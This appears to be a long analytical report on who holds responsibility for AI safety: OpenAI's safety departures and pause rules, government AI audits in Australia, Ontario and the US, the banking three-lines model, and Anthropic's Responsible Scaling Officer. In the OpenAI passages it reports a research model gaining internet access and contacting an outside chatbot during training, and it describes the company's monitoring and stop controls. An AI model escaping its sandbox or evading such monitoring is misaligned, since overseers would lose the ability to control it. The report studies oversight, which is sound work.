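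The most useful fact would be who made the August decision, which OpenAI had not revealed when The Next Web asked what would settle the dispute. If Jain's staff insisted on a pause and the researchers resisted, safety staff inside research have real influence. If Altman or the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was already worried and ordered it, the episode is evidence only that worried leaders will stop. A safety lead matters most when the leaders are not worried, and outsiders cannot tell from the pauses or the announcements about them what would happen then.

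OpenAI has made one change that reduces its dependence on any one person. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This gives more than one team the authority to stop work, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false.

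The rule covers models that misbehave while OpenAI trains or tests them, but not decisions to release products. All three teams also depend on the same monitoring system, so if it misses something, none of them will know. The safety and research teams have also had the same boss since July. The arrangement guards well against one person being asleep or on holiday, but less well against a common-cause failure.

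OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, an episode covered in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A second pause within two months makes it harder to dismiss the first as a gesture, but the incident behind it shows that the controls introduced in August had not prevented another model from getting out.

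### Why the leavers left

Several departing safety leads have criticised OpenAI, but their reasons for leaving vary. Leike was the bluntest, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Schulman left a few months later and spoke warmly of his colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work.

Brundage wanted to publish freely and found OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight, though he accepted that a company may reasonably have some. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. The Obsolete Newsletter suggested that his tone may have been friendly because he had few complaints, or because he feared that open criticism would discourage other careful people from joining the company.

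David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026, after the August pauses. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from launch to launch left OpenAI too little time to be careful. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, while OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety practices. His account deserves more weight than most because his job gave him an unusually good view of how the company prepared for launches. However, it is one person's judgement, and he is campaigning for the industry to adopt the standards of nuclear power plants.

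Some departures were involuntary. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that same month for mishandling sensitive information, a charge they dispute.

Money has also shaped what former employees reveal. From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and spoke to a journalist. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

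The record may also make OpenAI look worse than it was. By August, Business Insider had counted twelve executive departures in 2026, many of them by people who had nothing to do with safety, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. One person familiar with the changes told Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* that colleagues saw them as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. An anonymous insider has reasons to present it that way, but when so many executives leave at once, each safety exit is weaker evidence of a quarrel over safety. Gizmodo was sarcastic about the turnover but conceded that it had no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to ship faster when Heidecke left.

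Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Departures on that scale are harder to explain by ordinary turnover. He also thought the company was marginalising those who remained. He had quit in protest and acknowledged that he could not see what had happened behind the scenes, so his estimate is best read as an informed insider's count of colleagues he knew.

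Like the Dutch and Australian inquiries, a history based on departures leaves out most of the warnings that worked. A lead who persuades a team to spend another fortnight fixing a model does not resign, and neither the lead nor the company has much reason to tell a newspaper. Such a history also leaves out the leads who gave in, stayed and kept quiet.

### Other companies

Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI group within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. That month it put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of its responsible AI work, so the group continued under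 new management. As with Superalignment, having two leaders did little to protect the group once both were at odds with the company.

Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had already shrunk from about 30 members to roughly seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but lost the people who helped product designers apply them. The layoffs reduced capacity rather than removing a single accountable person, but they could leave the rule-writers overloaded.

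Meta's approach was closer to OpenAI's. In late 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group building its generative AI products, to bring them closer to development. Chen would offer the same arrangement in 2026, and it had the same weakness, because the people meant to raise concerns now worked for the managers whose products they might criticise.

Safety staff have also left Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded rival. In February 2025, after about six months there, Schulman left to join a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Scandinaro went to OpenAI a year later. That same month Mrinank Sharma, who led research on Anthropic's safeguards, resigned with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions, and wrote that he might study poetry. Anthropic still had other senior alignment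 researchers after each departure, including Leike.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a small safety team. In January 2026, CNN reported that three members, including the head of product safety, had announced in the preceding weeks that they were leaving. By then, users were getting the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, and regulators in several countries were demanding explanations. None of the three publicly blamed the company, and their departures may have been unrelated to the images. But when a small team loses three people in a few weeks, few remain who know how its safeguards work.

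## What have public auditors found where agencies named an official for AI?

Outsiders learned about the changes to OpenAI's safety teams mainly from resignations, leaks and company statements. Government agencies are easier to check, because public auditors can demand their records and publish what they find. Since early 2025, auditors in several countries have examined how governments manage AI, often where an agency or ministry had recently put a named official in charge of AI.

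Auditors mostly see documents, so they can establish whether an agency lists its AI systems, who has which role, and whether anyone recorded how a system performed after launch. They can seldom establish how many people a system harmed, or how much harm an official prevented. Caralee McLiesh, Australia's Auditor-General, acknowledged this limit in her office's first audit of an agency's AI, writing that the office would concentrate on governance while it built up the skills to test "how AI tools operate in practice". When auditors report "no evidence" of monitoring, they mean that the agency could not show them a record. Someone may have monitored the system without documenting it, but nobody else could check that work.

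### The Australian Taxation Office

The Australian National Audit Office started with the tax office, which uses AI to pick out doubtful tax claims, among other things. Its report, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), mainly covers the two years to June 2024. The auditors read records and emails, met staff and had them demonstrate the systems. They looked closely at 14 models that the tax office had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024.

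The auditors called the tax office's arrangements "partly effective". In May 2024 it was using 43 AI models of its own, and by August about 32 of them (74%) lacked the ethics assessment that its own rules required. The auditors found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored the 14 newer models. The panel that the tax office set up in November 2021 to deal with difficult ethical questions about data had not met by April 2024.

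These gaps could affect taxpayers. The tax office says a person makes every decision that affects a client, but 13 of the 43 models triggered some action automatically. Seven models selected cases for compliance action, and some of the other automatic actions blocked people from self-service, so they had to phone instead.

In November 2024, the tax office named its Chief Data Officer as the accountable official that the government's AI policy requires. Most of the auditors' evidence predates the appointment, so it doesn't show whether the appointment helped.

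The Chief Data Officer had far more help than the lone data protection officer in the invented city. The Chief Data Officer runs a division called Smarter Data, which has its own data scientists and, since January 2024, an AI governance team. Even so, the tax office told the auditors that limited resources had slowed its work on gaps in data governance.

The officer's formal powers were modest. Under the policy, an accountable official answers for carrying it out, reports new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency (which runs the policy), acts as a contact point, attends cross-government meetings and keeps up with changes in the rules. None of these duties includes the authority to stop a system. A senior manager can presumably halt work in their own division, but the policy gives them no power over a system that another division runs.

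The Chief Data Officer also had two responsibilities that can conflict. This officer owned both of the AI-related risks on the tax office's register of its most serious risks: getting too little value from data and analytics, and misusing them. Delaying a doubtful model would reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of getting too little value. The tax office planned to reduce both risks by carrying out its data strategy, which included delivering more AI.

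One benefit of giving both risks to one person is that the person has to weigh them against each other. But nobody else at that level was responsible only for preventing misuse. At the time of the audit, the tax office rated both risks above the level it was willing to accept.

### Systems missing from the list

In September 2024 the tax office told the auditors that the only AI it used was 43 models, eight approved generative AI tools, a website assistant and some AI in its call centres. The next month it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI, starting in 2016, to search 36 million documents for people and companies of interest and the links between them. It had since retired those models, but in January 2025 it told the auditors that it was using commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data.

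The tax office volunteered this information, so it was probably not hiding anything. It had no central inventory of its AI. Its list of the 43 models gave their names and when they ran, but not their purpose, what data they used or how well they worked.

An officer cannot answer for a system missing from the register, because they have made no decision about it to question. They can still fairly be asked about the register, for example whether they requested a list from every department and followed up on lists that looked too short.

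Missing systems also reduce the share of harmful tools that the officer's reviews catch. Suppose the invented city runs 50 AI tools, but its officer knows about and lists only 40. Five of the 50 are harmful, and she catches 80% of the harmful tools she reviews. If the ten missing tools were a random selection, on average one of them would be harmful and she would catch 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 of the five, or 64%.

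But the missing tools are unlikely to be a random selection, because a department is most likely to leave out a tool that nobody checked before use. If three of the five harmful tools are missing, she catches on average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of the five, or 32%. Even an officer with perfect judgement would catch only two.

An incomplete register can also make an agency look better than it is. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers 26 of the largest agencies in New South Wales, Australia, which account for 91% of the state's budgeted spending. The auditors examined AI at ten of them, chosen because they used it most or could gain most from it. All ten kept AI registers, but only six recorded every use. The other four recorded only the AI they had assessed under the state's assurance framework.

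Suppose an agency uses 60 AI systems and has assessed 15. If its register includes only assessed systems, it will list 15 systems with 15 assessments, which looks like perfect compliance, and the officer who is supposed to find unassessed systems will not see the other 45. The Australian tax office looked much worse, with 74% of its models unassessed, partly because it listed models whether or not anyone had assessed them.

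The Audit Office of NSW found that part of the growth in AI use came from suppliers adding it to software that agencies already had. Even a careful agency can miss AI added this way. If the city's payroll system gains an AI feature in a routine update, no department has bought anything, and nobody thinks to tell the officer.

Depending on how an agency defines AI, the officer responsible for it may have no responsibility for an automated system that does just as much harm. The tax office, for example, does not count rules-based analytics as AI, because such software does not infer how to produce its results. A register that used this definition would not have included Robodebt, which used a fixed rule to divide up people's annual income.

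American agencies have had similar trouble. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies in 2023 and found that most were not fully comprehensive and accurate. GAO noted in a 2025 report on generative AI that the Department of Defense does not have to submit an inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that reported federal AI use more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, though some of that increase may reflect better reporting.

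### Officials with several jobs, or none that anyone can find

US federal agencies have to name a chief AI officer. President Biden's administration created the post, and at least 57 agencies had named an officer by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. President Trump's administration kept the post in April 2025, when its budget office gave any executive agency without an officer 60 days to name one.

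It can be hard to find out who holds the post now. *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a list the trade publication GovCIO Media & Research updated on 19 October 2026, covers 25 departments and agencies. (In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence".) The list gives the officer as "unknown" at six of them, including the departments of Justice, Energy and Homeland Security. For the National Archives, it names two other officials who oversee AI.

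Seven of the 18 people on the list hold the post in an acting capacity, and at least nine also have another senior technology or data job. Some of the other names may be out of date. The Interior Department's plan for complying with the AI rules names an officer whose LinkedIn profile has shown a different job title since February.

A post listed as "unknown" may still be filled. GovCIO relied largely on agency websites and LinkedIn profiles, and staff inside an agency may know whom to ask. At Homeland Security and at Housing and Urban Development, the previous chief information officer had also been chief AI officer, and it was unclear whether the new chief information officer had taken on both posts. But if nobody outside an agency can find the officer's name, the agency loses one of the main advantages of having a single named officer. The Justice Department's first chief AI officer left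 in early 2025, and GovCIO's list still showed no successor more than a year and a half later.

GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reported in July 2026 that at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments had combined senior technology roles. Taka Ariga, who once held three posts at the Office of Personnel Management, including chief AI officer, told GovCIO that combining roles can speed up decisions and make accountability clearer. He also said small agencies may not be able to fund a separate post. But he added that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". The invented city's officer has the same problem, with more reviews than hours to do them.

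The best-known figure on combined posts comes from a survey by the Data Foundation and Deloitte, which found that 30% of the chief data officers who responded had also served as chief AI officer in 2025. The survey went to 189 people and had a 12% response rate, so the 30% represents only about seven of roughly 23 respondents. The roster is therefore better evidence that combined posts are common.

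Combining the roles of chief information officer and chief AI officer also risks a conflict of interest. A chief information officer usually runs the agency's computer systems, and one who is also chief AI officer has to judge whether those systems are safe. EU law would probably bar a data protection officer from also serving as chief information officer, but no such rule covers American chief AI officers.

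Brookings describes chief AI officers as responsible for both ensuring compliance and championing their agency's AI strategy, so even an officer with no other job has mixed duties. Championing the strategy may be getting more weight. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) concluded that the Trump administration was concentrating on speeding up adoption, and warned that the results might be uneven across agencies.

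### Who can stop a system?

The American rules are stricter than the Australian ones about systems that fail their checks. US agencies must apply minimum safeguards to AI they classify as high-impact, and must safely stop using any that does not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, but the agency must publish the waiver, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 memorandum.

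Unlike the invented city's check, which fails open, this one *fails closed* on paper, because a non-compliant system has to stop unless the officer signs a waiver. An empty post should therefore lead to fewer systems in use.

The rule works only if someone puts the system on the inventory, classifies it as high-impact and notices that a safeguard is missing. If the officer was the only person doing those things, the system will keep running after the officer leaves.

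Ontario, Canada's most populous province, has a more structured approval process. A division under the Chief AI and Technology Officer plans, carries out and monitors the provincial public service's AI strategy. Ministries submit a workbook for each proposed project, a steering committee endorses it and a council of technology executives approves it.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which covers January to November 2025, found that the ministry in charge had not yet set roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking projects after endorsement. A project could therefore pass all the checks and then perform badly without anyone being responsible for noticing.

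The auditors also found that the ministry had not blocked many unsafe AI websites, although its own monitoring showed that staff were visiting them. That monitoring recorded about 12,000 public servants visiting around 400 AI websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft's security software gave 244 of those sites a score of five or less out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe. The only approved tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for 6% of use. In February 2025 the federal government and British Columbia blocked one AI website over privacy and security concerns. Ontario's ministry warned its staff about the site that month and blocked it in March.

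The auditors addressed their recommendation to block unsafe sites to the ministry's Cyber Security Division, not to the division under the Chief AI and Technology Officer. This split is reasonable because blocking websites is a security team's job, but it means the Chief AI and Technology Officer may have to persuade another division to block a site. Ontario also shows that a list of risky systems achieves little unless somebody is responsible for acting on it.

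A purchasing agency can also settle the important questions about a system before an AI official sees it. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers of AI *scribes*, which listen to a medical appointment and write the notes. Evaluators tested each scribe on two simulated consultations. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine made up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.

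These suppliers won approval because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. No criterion had a minimum score. A supplier that scored zero on accuracy, security and controls against bias could still have earned 407 of the 530 points, above the pass mark of 371.

Supply Ontario consulted the health ministry and two health organisations when it designed the process. The auditors did not list the Chief AI and Technology Officer's ministry among those consulted. This audit came closer than most to measuring harm, though the patients were simulated. Doctors had official guidance to check the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

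### Advice on the riskiest systems

Australia's federal AI Review Committee, new in 2026, gives agencies outside advice on their riskiest uses of AI. The advice is non-binding, so the agency still makes the decision, much as a data controller does when its data protection officer objects.

A government-wide committee has an advantage over an agency's own officer because the head of the department it advises does not set its pay or write its appraisals. It can also compare similar systems across agencies more easily. However, it can only advise on systems it hears about. If the tax office had left a high-risk system off its list, its accountable official could not have reported it, and the committee would have had nothing to review.

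New South Wales has its own committee with the same name, which advises on high-risk uses in the state. One of its first cases was a system that Transport for NSW introduced in July 2024 to find seatbelt offences in roadside camera photographs. The AI only filters the images, and at least three people check each possible offence before the state issues a fine. The system promptly deletes photographs that show no offence. Transport for NSW recognised early that the law needed to change, and the amendments passed in 2023, before the state began issuing these fines.

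Researchers at Monash University estimated that the scheme would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years. The state auditors presented it as a good example of building controls in from the start. But they did not separate what the committee changed from what Transport for NSW would have done anyway, and the agency already had experience with phone-detection cameras. The case is also a weak test of non-binding advice, because the agency was careful and the road-safety project was popular. A harder test would be a case where a minister wants to launch a system quickly and the committee advises against it.

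### Is naming an official only a first step?

Defenders of these posts can reply that it is too early to judge them. Australian agencies had until 30 November 2024 to name their accountable officials. An official has to be in charge before an agency can build a register, write a policy and start monitoring dozens of models, and that work takes more than a few months.

The order in which agencies have acted fits this reply. The state auditors in New South Wales checked which parts of governance the ten agencies had considered in relation to AI:

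| Part of governance | Agencies (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Who is accountable for AI | 10 |
| Staff training | 8 |
| Regular reporting to senior management or a governance body | 7 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| IT policies, including testing | 4 |
| Purchasing | 1 |

Accountability came first everywhere, and purchasing, where Ontario's trouble with AI scribes started, came last. Agencies would produce the same table if they did the easiest thing first and then stopped. Deciding who is accountable can take one meeting, but changing how an agency buys software takes new contracts, new tests and the cooperation of people who don't work for the AI official.

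EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), coordinated by Israel's state comptroller, combined work by 12 national audit offices, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland, between May 2024 and December 2025. The offices used a shared list of more than 92 questions on nine topics. All the countries reported having a dedicated oversight body for AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Every country also reported a shortage of AI experts, and governments did not consistently monitor and evaluate their AI projects.

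These results describe whole governments, so they are weak evidence about any particular agency or official. Some audit offices could not answer every question, and the offices had to group differing answers under common terms to compare them. Still, the auditors concluded that institutional ownership was more developed than practical guidance, and state auditors in New South Wales found the same.

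The best evidence would come from auditors asking the same agencies the same questions again, and New South Wales comes closest to this. In 2025, fewer than half of the agencies its auditors examined had formal AI policies and only a quarter had AI strategies, according to IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector*. The auditors recommended that agencies write policies and create central inventories. In 2026, five of the ten agencies examined had a policy, five had a strategy and all ten had some kind of register.

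The apparent progress may partly reflect a difference in samples. For 2026, the auditors chose agencies that used AI heavily or had the most to gain from it, and such agencies probably have better policies than the rest. Across the state's large agencies, 42% of all the weaknesses the auditors found in 2026 were repeats, up from 33% a year earlier. Most of the repeats had nothing to do with AI, but they show how often agencies leave known problems unfixed.

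The Australian National Audit Office found that 27 federal bodies were using AI in 2022–23, and 44% of them had internal policies for it. A year later, 56 bodies were using AI and 64% had policies, but the number using it without a policy had still risen from about 15 to 20. These changes came before agencies had to name accountable officials, so some of the later progress would probably have happened without the officials.

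Neither Ontario nor the Australian tax office has had a follow-up audit yet. Ontario's ministry says it has blocked high-risk AI websites since the audit and raised monthly Copilot Chat users to about 23,000. The auditors have not verified this and plan to check it in a follow-up report after two years. The Australian National Audit Office lists the tax office's data governance only as something it "could examine", and its *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* gives no date.

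The American evidence gives less support to the "first step" argument, because the posts are older and many of the first officers have left. The research institute Stanford HAI (2025) examined whether 266 federal agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published compliance plans, and noted that agencies had carried out earlier AI directives weakly and inconsistently. GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS, the American tax agency, was still using interim processes to govern its AI in 2025. A first step helps only if the next officer continues the work, which is hard for an acting officer with two other jobs.

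These audits cannot show whether naming an official led to improvement. The auditors did not compare similar agencies with and without an official, and could not have done so in New South Wales, where all ten agencies had considered who was accountable. The tax office's own deadlines will be a more useful test. It moved the deadline for finishing its AI policy from 2024 to December 2025, and promised to monitor all its AI models by December 2026. If auditors later find that the accountable official met the 2026 deadline and that someone acted on the monitoring results, they will have better evidence that the post is useful than the appointment alone provides.

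## How do organisations divide the responsibility among several people?

Naming an official does not settle what everyone else has to do. Five questions make it easier to compare arrangements: who proposes an AI system, who reviews it, who decides, who can stop it, and who checks afterwards that the others did their jobs. In the invented city, the head of benefits proposed the screening tool, decided to use it and can switch it off. The data protection officer reviews it if she has time, and nobody checks afterwards.

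Large banks divide responsibility using the three lines model. OpenAI has a staff committee that advises the chief executive. Anthropic gives one officer a part in each major decision and lets employees report problems to someone else. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI assigns four kinds of responsibility to different levels of a company.

### The three lines model

Banks and their supervisors were already using the three lines model when the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) described it in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013). The IIA revised the model in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020) and dropped "defense" from the name to stress that risk management should also help an organisation reach its goals.

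The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The first line is the departments that run an activity and manage its risks from day to day. The second line is specialists in fields such as risk, compliance and security, who advise and monitor those departments and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well everyone else manages risk and reports to the governing body, such as a company board or a city council. Internal audit has to be independent of management. The specialists usually belong to management, although the IIA allows some of them to report to the governing body as well.

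In the invented city, the head of benefits would still propose and run the screening tool, and the data protection officer would still review it. The main addition would be a city auditor, who would sample some tools each year, check whether they were reviewed and whether departments acted on the reviews, and report to the council. The auditor would not need to understand machine learning to notice that a tool went live in March but was not reviewed until June.

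Under the IIA's model, each organisation decides whether its specialists can block a department or only object. A specialist's warning could therefore stop a system in one organisation but not in another, even if both follow the model.

In their 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks rely on, known as SR 11-7, American bank regulators asked for "effective challenge" by people who had not built the model. They said this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A captured officer has the wrong incentives, a sidelined one has no influence, and an overloaded one may be competent but has no time to review properly.

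### The critics in banking

Critics doubt that the three lines provide this kind of challenge. The British parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after banks were caught rigging a benchmark interest rate. The commission's report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that the three-lines model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

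JPMorgan Chase's trading losses of 2012 are an example of divided responsibility. One unit of the bank built up huge positions in complex financial contracts and also developed a new formula for measuring their risk. Reviewers elsewhere in the bank approved the formula, and the unit's reported risk fell by about half. The bank later found errors in the calculation and went back to the old formula, but it lost at least $6.2 billion. Its own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure from the trading unit. According to a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report, the unit breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. These breaches set off alarms, but nobody stopped the trading in time.

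Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions*, traced such failures to four weaknesses. The people who take risks have little incentive to limit them, the specialists lack independence and often expertise, and internal auditors can misjudge which risks deserve their attention. Arndorfer and Minto proposed treating bank supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line.

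These cases are good evidence that an organisation can have all three lines and still fail badly, but weak evidence that it would do better without them. Nearly all large banks had adopted the model, including those that came through the financial crisis in good shape, so researchers have no obvious comparison group.

### Three lines in an AI company

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI described how AI companies could use the three lines of defence model. Research and product teams would be the first line, specialists such as risk managers and compliance staff the second, and internal audit the third. He argued that this could reveal risks that nobody was covering and help the board oversee management. He based this argument on how the model ought to work, because he had no results from AI companies to draw on.

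In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors, whom these developers seemed to lack, could find safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that this might not be enough, since a model can gain dangerous abilities during training and an auditor who visits once a year would learn of them late.

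An AI company also has a staffing problem that a bank mostly does not, because few people can judge whether a new model is dangerous and many of them work in the company's research teams. In three lines model terms, OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation moved much of the second line under the managers of the first. The IIA's 2020 version allows the two lines to be blended, but blending them makes internal audit more important, because the auditors are then the only people in the company who can assess the safety work without answering to the head of research. The governance sections of OpenAI's two published frameworks give internal auditors no role in decisions about models.

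At the companies that build the most powerful AI models, the three lines model is still mainly a proposal. Banks and insurers that use AI are better placed to adopt it, because their existing specialists and auditors can extend their work to AI.

### An advisory group under the chief executive

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The rules centre on the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company.

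Before a release, staff test the model and report on what it can do. The group then judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it has, the group receives a second report, on how the model could still lead to severe harm and how well the planned protections work. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or, if it finds the protections inadequate, recommend stronger ones or a more restricted release. It aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership, defined in Appendix B as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

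Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, chooses whether to reappoint members when their one-year terms end, and provides the money and staff for the work. The chair makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, because under Appendix B the group has no power to "filibuster".

The rule that leadership doesn't have to wait for the group's review has a reasonable motive. Without it, members could block a release by never finishing their review, which would give them a veto that nobody chose to grant. But the rule also allows a chief executive who is in a hurry to skip the review.

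The group has more power over findings than over releases. It approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm and has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. A finding that a model is Critical triggers OpenAI's commitment to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Leadership could still overrule the group, but it would contradict a finding that OpenAI has promised to document and that employees can request a summary of.

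The board is the only body in Appendix B with authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers depend on the directors finding out about a decision in time.

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to approve releases. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without that board's approval, which Microsoft first denied and then confirmed. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. These events predate Appendix B, but its design has the same weakness, because directors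 can reverse only decisions they know about.

OpenAI's release documents show that the Safety Advisory Group meets and reaches findings. For example, the April 2025 safety report on the o3 and o4-mini models recorded the group's conclusion that neither had reached the High level. OpenAI has not published a case in which leadership overruled the group or the board reversed a decision. There may have been no such cases, or OpenAI may not have disclosed them.

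### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI's plans for the Preparedness Framework as a rewrite, but OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework and extend beyond it. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of Appendix B by the end of November, so the 2025 rules on who decides appear to still be in force.

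In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one, but it rated Astra as Critical under the existing version. In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any major reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

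A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarised OpenAI's 18 November account of its safety measures. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions made at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and when staff disagree about publishing it, the group now decides.

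OpenAI has built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The models also stop if the system becomes unavailable.

Even when a system can be stopped quickly, someone has to decide to stop it. In the incident that led to the September pause, the model sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers only the most urgent alerts, and this alert may not have been one of them. The incident is still the best public evidence of how the shared stop authority works in practice.

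OpenAI's other governing document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The Frontier Governance Framework divides responsibility mainly by country. OpenAI's American operating company answers for compliance with the Californian law, and its Irish subsidiary answers for compliance with the EU code. The subsidiary's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The document refers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on a release. The Irish directors therefore have to oversee risks from models that another company builds and that the American chief executive or a delegate clears for release.

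The document also shows that written rules can go out of date quickly. It lists the head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but nobody seemed to hold that title three months later.

### One officer, with ways around them

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to giving a single person stop authority. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for putting the policy into practice. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, gives the officer six duties:

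- proposing changes to the policy
- approving decisions about developing or releasing models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone has broken the policy
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

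Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Internal experts write it, and other staff look for gaps and errors. The chief executive and the officer then jointly decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for the company's plans. They pass their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors.

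The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the fact. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer had to share a decision to go ahead with them before acting on it. Under the current version, both the board and the trust must approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because rival models are already as dangerous. This extra check is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure will often find that argument tempting.

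Joint approval seems to mean that the officer can stop a release by refusing to sign, although the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer's signature adds protection only if the officer judges independently of the chief executive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer, how long the term is, or who can remove them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His rank reduces the risk that he will be sidelined. But a chief science officer helps decide what a company trains, so he may be judging his own decisions. Under the test in *X-FAB Dresden*, a data protection officer could not combine the two roles.

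### Reporting a problem past the officer

Anthropic mainly addresses the risk of relying on one person by letting employees bypass its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report a suspected breach anonymously, but the reports went to the officer, who also kept the board informed about breaches. Reports could reach a director through a separate process only if they concerned the officer's own conduct.

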